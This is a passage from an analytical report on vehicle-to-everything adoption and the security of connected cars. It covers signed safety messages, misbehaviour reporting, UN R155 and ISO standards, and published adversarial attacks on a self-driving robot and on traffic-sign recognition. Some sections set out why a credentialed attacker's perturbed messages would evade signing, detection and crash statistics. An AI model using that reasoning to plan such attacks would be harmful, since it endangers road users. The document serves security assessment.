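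The United States has been slow to deploy vehicle-to-everything (V2X) technology. Deployment fell in 2020 when the Cadillac CTS, which had the equipment, went out of production, according to Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X*. When the federal government released a national deployment plan in August 2024, LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk* described the rollout up to then as slow and uneven. The plan stalled within months, and 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes a pause in 2025 to the change of administration. 5GAA is an association of car, telecommunications and technology companies that promotes cellular V2X (C-V2X), so it has little reason to exaggerate the setback. Some local projects went ahead, and in August 2025 Atlanta became the first US "Day One Deployment District" for C-V2X.

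The radio link worked well enough under easy conditions in closed-course tests described in *Research on Connected Vehicle Technology* (2024), a report by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Both the older short-range radio and the cellular one sent basic safety messages (BSMs) ten times a second. The tests used a few cars with a clear path between them and no radio interference. In dense traffic, lost or delayed messages could leave gaps in a classifier's input window even without an attack.

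Volkswagen is the clearest example of deployment in Europe. Its *A milestone for greater road safety* counts more than two million cars built with Car2X, a system that exchanges messages directly with other vehicles and roadside equipment up to 800 meters away. *It starts with a signal* (2025), from the group's software company CARIAD, gives a figure of 2.3 million. Both are production figures, and drivers have to switch the system on, so fewer cars use it. Roadside equipment is also spreading. Germany's motorway operator has fitted more than 1,000 roadworks trailers with Car2X, and Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network. But 5GAA describes European policy as fragmented, with unresolved questions about how different radio technologies should share the available frequencies.

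China has the largest government C-V2X program, with full coverage in 20 cities and more than 11,000 roadside units, according to TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026). Carmakers have been slower to take part, with fewer than 30 mass-production models equipped and penetration of about 4% in 2025. That figure is probably a share of new cars, because GII Korea's *Vehicle Road Cloud Integration C-V2X Industry* gives a factory-fitting rate of 2.21% for 2024, or about 500,000 passenger cars. The share of all cars on Chinese roads would be lower still. TechInsights expects about 25% by 2030 and GII Korea expects just over 8% by 2028, so both can be right only if the share roughly triples in two years.

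ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) reports that C-V2X made up 82% of in-car V2X units shipped in 2025, up from 57% in 2022, as China overtook Europe. These figures may overstate how many cars read each other's messages, because 5GAA uses "C-V2X" for both direct messages between cars and services that run over the mobile network. A car that only receives hazard warnings from a server could therefore count as C-V2X-equipped.

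Low adoption limits the benefits of the technology more than it limits an attacker. If 4% of cars on a road had the equipment, two cars that met at random would both have it in only one of 625 encounters. An attacker brings their own transmitter, so only the victim's car needs a receiver, and one car in 25 would have one.

### What cars do with the messages

Volkswagen's system mainly displays warnings about traffic jams, accidents, roadworks and approaching emergency vehicles. With the optional Travel Assist, the car can also slow down for the end of a queue that is not yet visible and use received data to control its acceleration during assisted lane changes. A false message that passed the vehicle's checks might therefore change the car's speed, within the limits of the assistance system.

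None of this requires a maneuver classifier, because a simple rule could slow the car when a message reports a queue or a stationary car ahead. Volkswagen doesn't specify what kind of software makes the decision, so its description is not evidence that a production car acts on a neural network's interpretation of signals from nearby cars. 5GAA's members also concentrate on warnings for now.

This may change as safety ratings begin to reward connected cars. According to 5GAA, China's rating program is exploring warnings triggered by C-V2X for 2027, and its European counterpart is considering functions that intervene in driving for 2029. CARIAD cites a simulation study in which partial braking triggered by V2X messages could prevent 80% of the crashes examined. Automatic braking can help when a driver would react too late, but it removes the driver's chance to recognize a false alarm before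 the car brakes.

5GAA expects automated vehicles to eventually exchange their intentions and negotiate maneuvers. If a car broadcasts that it is about to change lanes, the receiver no longer has to infer this from speed and steering. An attacker could then broadcast a false intention without calculating a perturbation. The receiver might still use a maneuver classifier to check the broadcast, which would give the attacker a reason to fool the classifier as well.

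Several related technologies are already in use, but they don't depend on messages from neighboring cars. Driver-monitoring systems watch the driver, and automated cars predict the movements of other road users from their own cameras, radar and lidar. Insurance and fleet telematics assess driving from a vehicle's own data. The most likely attacker of a telematics system is the driver, who might want to hide harsh braking, and the most likely harm is a wrong score or premium.

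### What a signature proves

A connected car signs each message with a private key and supplies a certificate, issued by a trusted authority, that the receiver uses to check the signature. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, which represents vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and research organizations, describes the European arrangement in *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021). Each car has a long-term certificate for enrolling in the system and uses pseudonym certificates for everyday messages to protect the driver's privacy.

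| Attack | Does signing prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials invents messages | yes |
| An outsider changes another car's speed report in transit | yes |
| An outsider resends an old message | only if the receiver also checks its time or location |
| Someone with a valid certificate signs a false speed | no |
| Someone alters the speed inside the car before the radio unit signs it | no |
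| Someone with several valid certificates imitates several cars | not by itself |

An attacker who sends perturbed driving signals from their own car belongs in the fourth row, or in the fifth if they alter the data before it reaches the radio unit.

Stronger cryptography would not stop this attacker. 5GAA is preparing for quantum computers that could break current signatures and let outsiders forge messages, but new signatures would stop only those outsiders.

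Pseudonym certificates also make some forms of misbehavior detection harder. Sarker and Shen's detector made better predictions when it allowed for each driver's usual deviation from a traffic model, but a receiver cannot easily learn the habits of an unfamiliar driver whose pseudonym changes. It can still compare the last few seconds of messages, though a slow drift in the reported speed might stay within the limits for each pseudonym.

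### Reporting a car that sends false data

Misbehavior reporting is meant for senders whose credentials are valid but whose messages are not credible. A receiving car checks whether the movement described in a message is plausible and consistent, and reports any problem to a central misbehavior authority, which can compare reports from many vehicles. If the authority concludes that the sender is faulty or malicious, the system can revoke the sender's credentials so that other cars stop accepting its messages.

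The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's account shows that this work was still unfinished in 2021. PRESERVE, a European project that ended in 2015, designed a module to check incoming messages and generate reports, but did not specify how to combine the checks. A later French project, SCA, tested in-car detection in simulations, on laboratory equipment and on the road, but tested the central authority's methods only in simulation. The consortium notes that simulation allowed more scenarios and produced large sets of reports for machine learning. However, a central system that learns from simulated reports could mistake real sensor errors for attacks.

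By the end of 2025, 5GAA had published reports on managing credentials for commercial use and on assessing how far one vehicle should trust data from another, but it still listed credential management among the obstacles to full deployment. This suggests that carmakers did not yet have a routine, shared way to identify and exclude cars that send false data, though some regions may have been further ahead.

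The volume of reports would be a practical difficulty. A car within range of 20 others receives about 200 messages a second. At the false-alarm rates of 3.4% to 7.9% calculated earlier, Sarker's detector would wrongly flag between 7 and 16 messages every second. Cars would have to combine many suspicious messages into one report, or use much stricter thresholds, which would let more small perturbations through.

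Revocation is also too slow to protect the first victim, because a maneuver lasts a few seconds and the authority needs time to collect reports, reach a decision and distribute it. Revocation could deter someone who plans repeated attacks from the same car, but only if the perturbation is large enough for the receivers to notice.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity in the European Union and several other markets, though not in the United States. It requires manufacturers to have an approved cybersecurity management system and to assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle. Its list of threats includes malicious messages from other vehicles, and the corresponding measure is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. Signing does this, but it does not stop malicious messages from senders who hold valid credentials.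 The regulation also requires measures to detect and prevent attacks, which could include misbehavior detection, but the manufacturer chooses the method.

ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard, describes how to do this kind of risk assessment. Engineers identify possible attacks, estimate how feasible and harmful each one is, and decide how to treat the risk. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the system that an attacker needs. An attack on a private maneuver classifier would probably be rated low for feasibility, because outsiders normally cannot read its outputs. The rating should rise if a copy of the classifier becomes available.

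ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define safety requirements, use suitable data, test the component and justify with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A classifier's tendency to mislabel slightly altered signals is relevant to that justification, whether an attacker or ordinary sensor error altered them. None of the three documents sets a maximum success rate for adversarial perturbations, so developers have to decide which attacks to test and what result is good enough.

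### Attacks on a small self-driving platform

Physical experiments can reveal delays and control problems that a recording omits. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small robots that use a single camera to follow a track. A neural network uses each image to predict a point to steer toward, and a controller turns that point into a steering command. The published measurements come from one robot, the Yahboom X3.

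Each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack, with ten runs per attack. Nguyen and colleagues tried five classes of attack. Two, FGSM and PGD (projected gradient descent), alter the camera image. Man-in-the-middle attacks replace data on its way to or from the network. Denial-of-service attacks delay or drop images, and phantom attacks project false lane lines onto the floor. The table gives the average difference from the normal steering command, in the controller's own units:

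| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Noise added to camera images | 0.196 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
| Synthetic camera images | 0.342 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Steering output replaced | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Images delayed | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Images dropped | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
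| False lane lines projected | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |

Replacing the steering output had the largest average effect, but the effect varied so much between runs that the difference from normal driving was not statistically significant. This attack doesn't exploit any weakness in the neural network, because an attacker who can replace the output can choose the steering command without an adversarial perturbation.

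The PGD result is harder to interpret because most of the perturbation was probably random noise. The attack started from noise of up to 1 unit per pixel value, then took ten steps of 0.01, so the search could move each value by no more than 0.1. The noise was also large, since one unit is almost a quarter of the full brightness range. A test with random noise of the same size would show how much the gradient contributed.

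PGD also made processing take about 35 times as long, because the robot's own computer had to calculate the perturbation. The robot was therefore steering by old images as well as altered ones. The delay was probably not the main cause of the steering errors, since delaying or dropping images alone had much less effect. An attacker using BSMs would calculate the perturbation on their own equipment, so the attack would not slow down the victim's classifier in this way.

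Other figures also warrant caution. The 1,317% increase in processing time for delayed images is reported as highly significant, but its 95% confidence interval, from −1,104% to 3,738%, includes zero.

The robots traveled at 1–2 m/s, so each attack covered only about 8 to 16 meters. They had no radar or second camera to check the attacked camera against, and Nguyen and colleagues tested no defenses. The attacker already had access to the robot's software, network weights and internal communications, except in the phantom attack, which needed only a projector. The experiment measured steering commands instead of collisions or lane departures. It is good evidence that altered inputs can disturb a physical control system, but it didn't involve a maneuver classifier or messages from another vehicle.

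### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Traffic-sign recognition is a better test of how laboratory results carry over to products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a car under real driving conditions. This result shows that such an attack is possible, but not how many cars are vulnerable to it.

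Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks and tested them on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The attacks use stickers to hide a STOP sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from the car. They designed the stickers on two substitute networks, without access to the cars' software. They tried 30 combinations of attack, substitute network, sign and car three times each, using only signs that the car could recognize.

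| Attack | Success against unfamiliar networks in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The two successful combinations hid the STOP sign from the same car in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The attack with the highest original success rate failed on every car, so the original rates did not predict which attack would do best. Poor reproduction probably does not explain this failure, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the attack under its original laboratory conditions, it succeeded in 98.7% of cases, almost exactly the published rate.

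#### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from how cars store detections. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car could detect the sign.

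If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it each time, the sign stays hidden all ten times in only 35% of cases. Making a false sign appear is much easier because one wrong detection is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of success each time would succeed at least once in 65% of cases. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

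However, memory cannot explain every failed attack on the commercial cars. All six attacks failed on the one car without memory, and the only car that an attack fooled had memory. Differences between the substitute networks and the cars' own software probably also contributed to the failures.

A similar memory in a system that uses maneuver labels would make some attacks harder and others easier. If the system kept a "lane change" label until the maneuver ended, an attacker would have to suppress that label in every window. If it kept a "braking" label the same way, a single false one might make the car slow down for several seconds.

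#### How far the result generalizes

Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time. The cars drove at only 5 mph, on a rooftop parking area in bright sunlight. Wang and colleagues judged success by the sign shown on the car's display, but the car or its driver might still stop when the symbol is missing.

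The estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars with sign recognition is too high. It counts every car that five brands sold in 2023, but the test covered only four brands, with one model from each. Other models from the same brand may use different cameras or software.

Even so, the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% shows that success on research networks can poorly predict success on products. It would be wrong to reduce the 71.49% success rate of Sarker's attack on maneuver classifiers by the same factor, because that attack queries its target, while the sign attacks had to work without queries. A closer comparison would test prepared signal perturbations on several manufacturers' classifiers without letting the attacker query them.

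### Would anyone notice an attack on the road?

A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that these attacks don't work, because few cars receive safety messages and fewer let those messages influence their speed. If no production car relies on a maneuver classifier that uses those messages, an attack on such a classifier cannot cause a crash, even if it works in the laboratory.

A successful attack would also be hard to recognize. It might look like an ordinary rear-end collision, and investigators could easily blame a distracted driver or a short following distance. To establish the cause, they would need the messages the car received, the labels its classifier produced and an independent record of what the sender actually did. A crash recorder that stores only the car's own speed and braking would not be enough.

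Crash statistics would not reveal a small number of attacks either. CARIAD reports about 45,000 injury crashes in Germany in 2024 in which one vehicle ran into another traveling in the same direction. Ten crashes caused by false messages would be about 0.02% of that total, far less than the normal variation from year to year. An attack that caused only a sudden slowdown would probably not appear in crash statistics.
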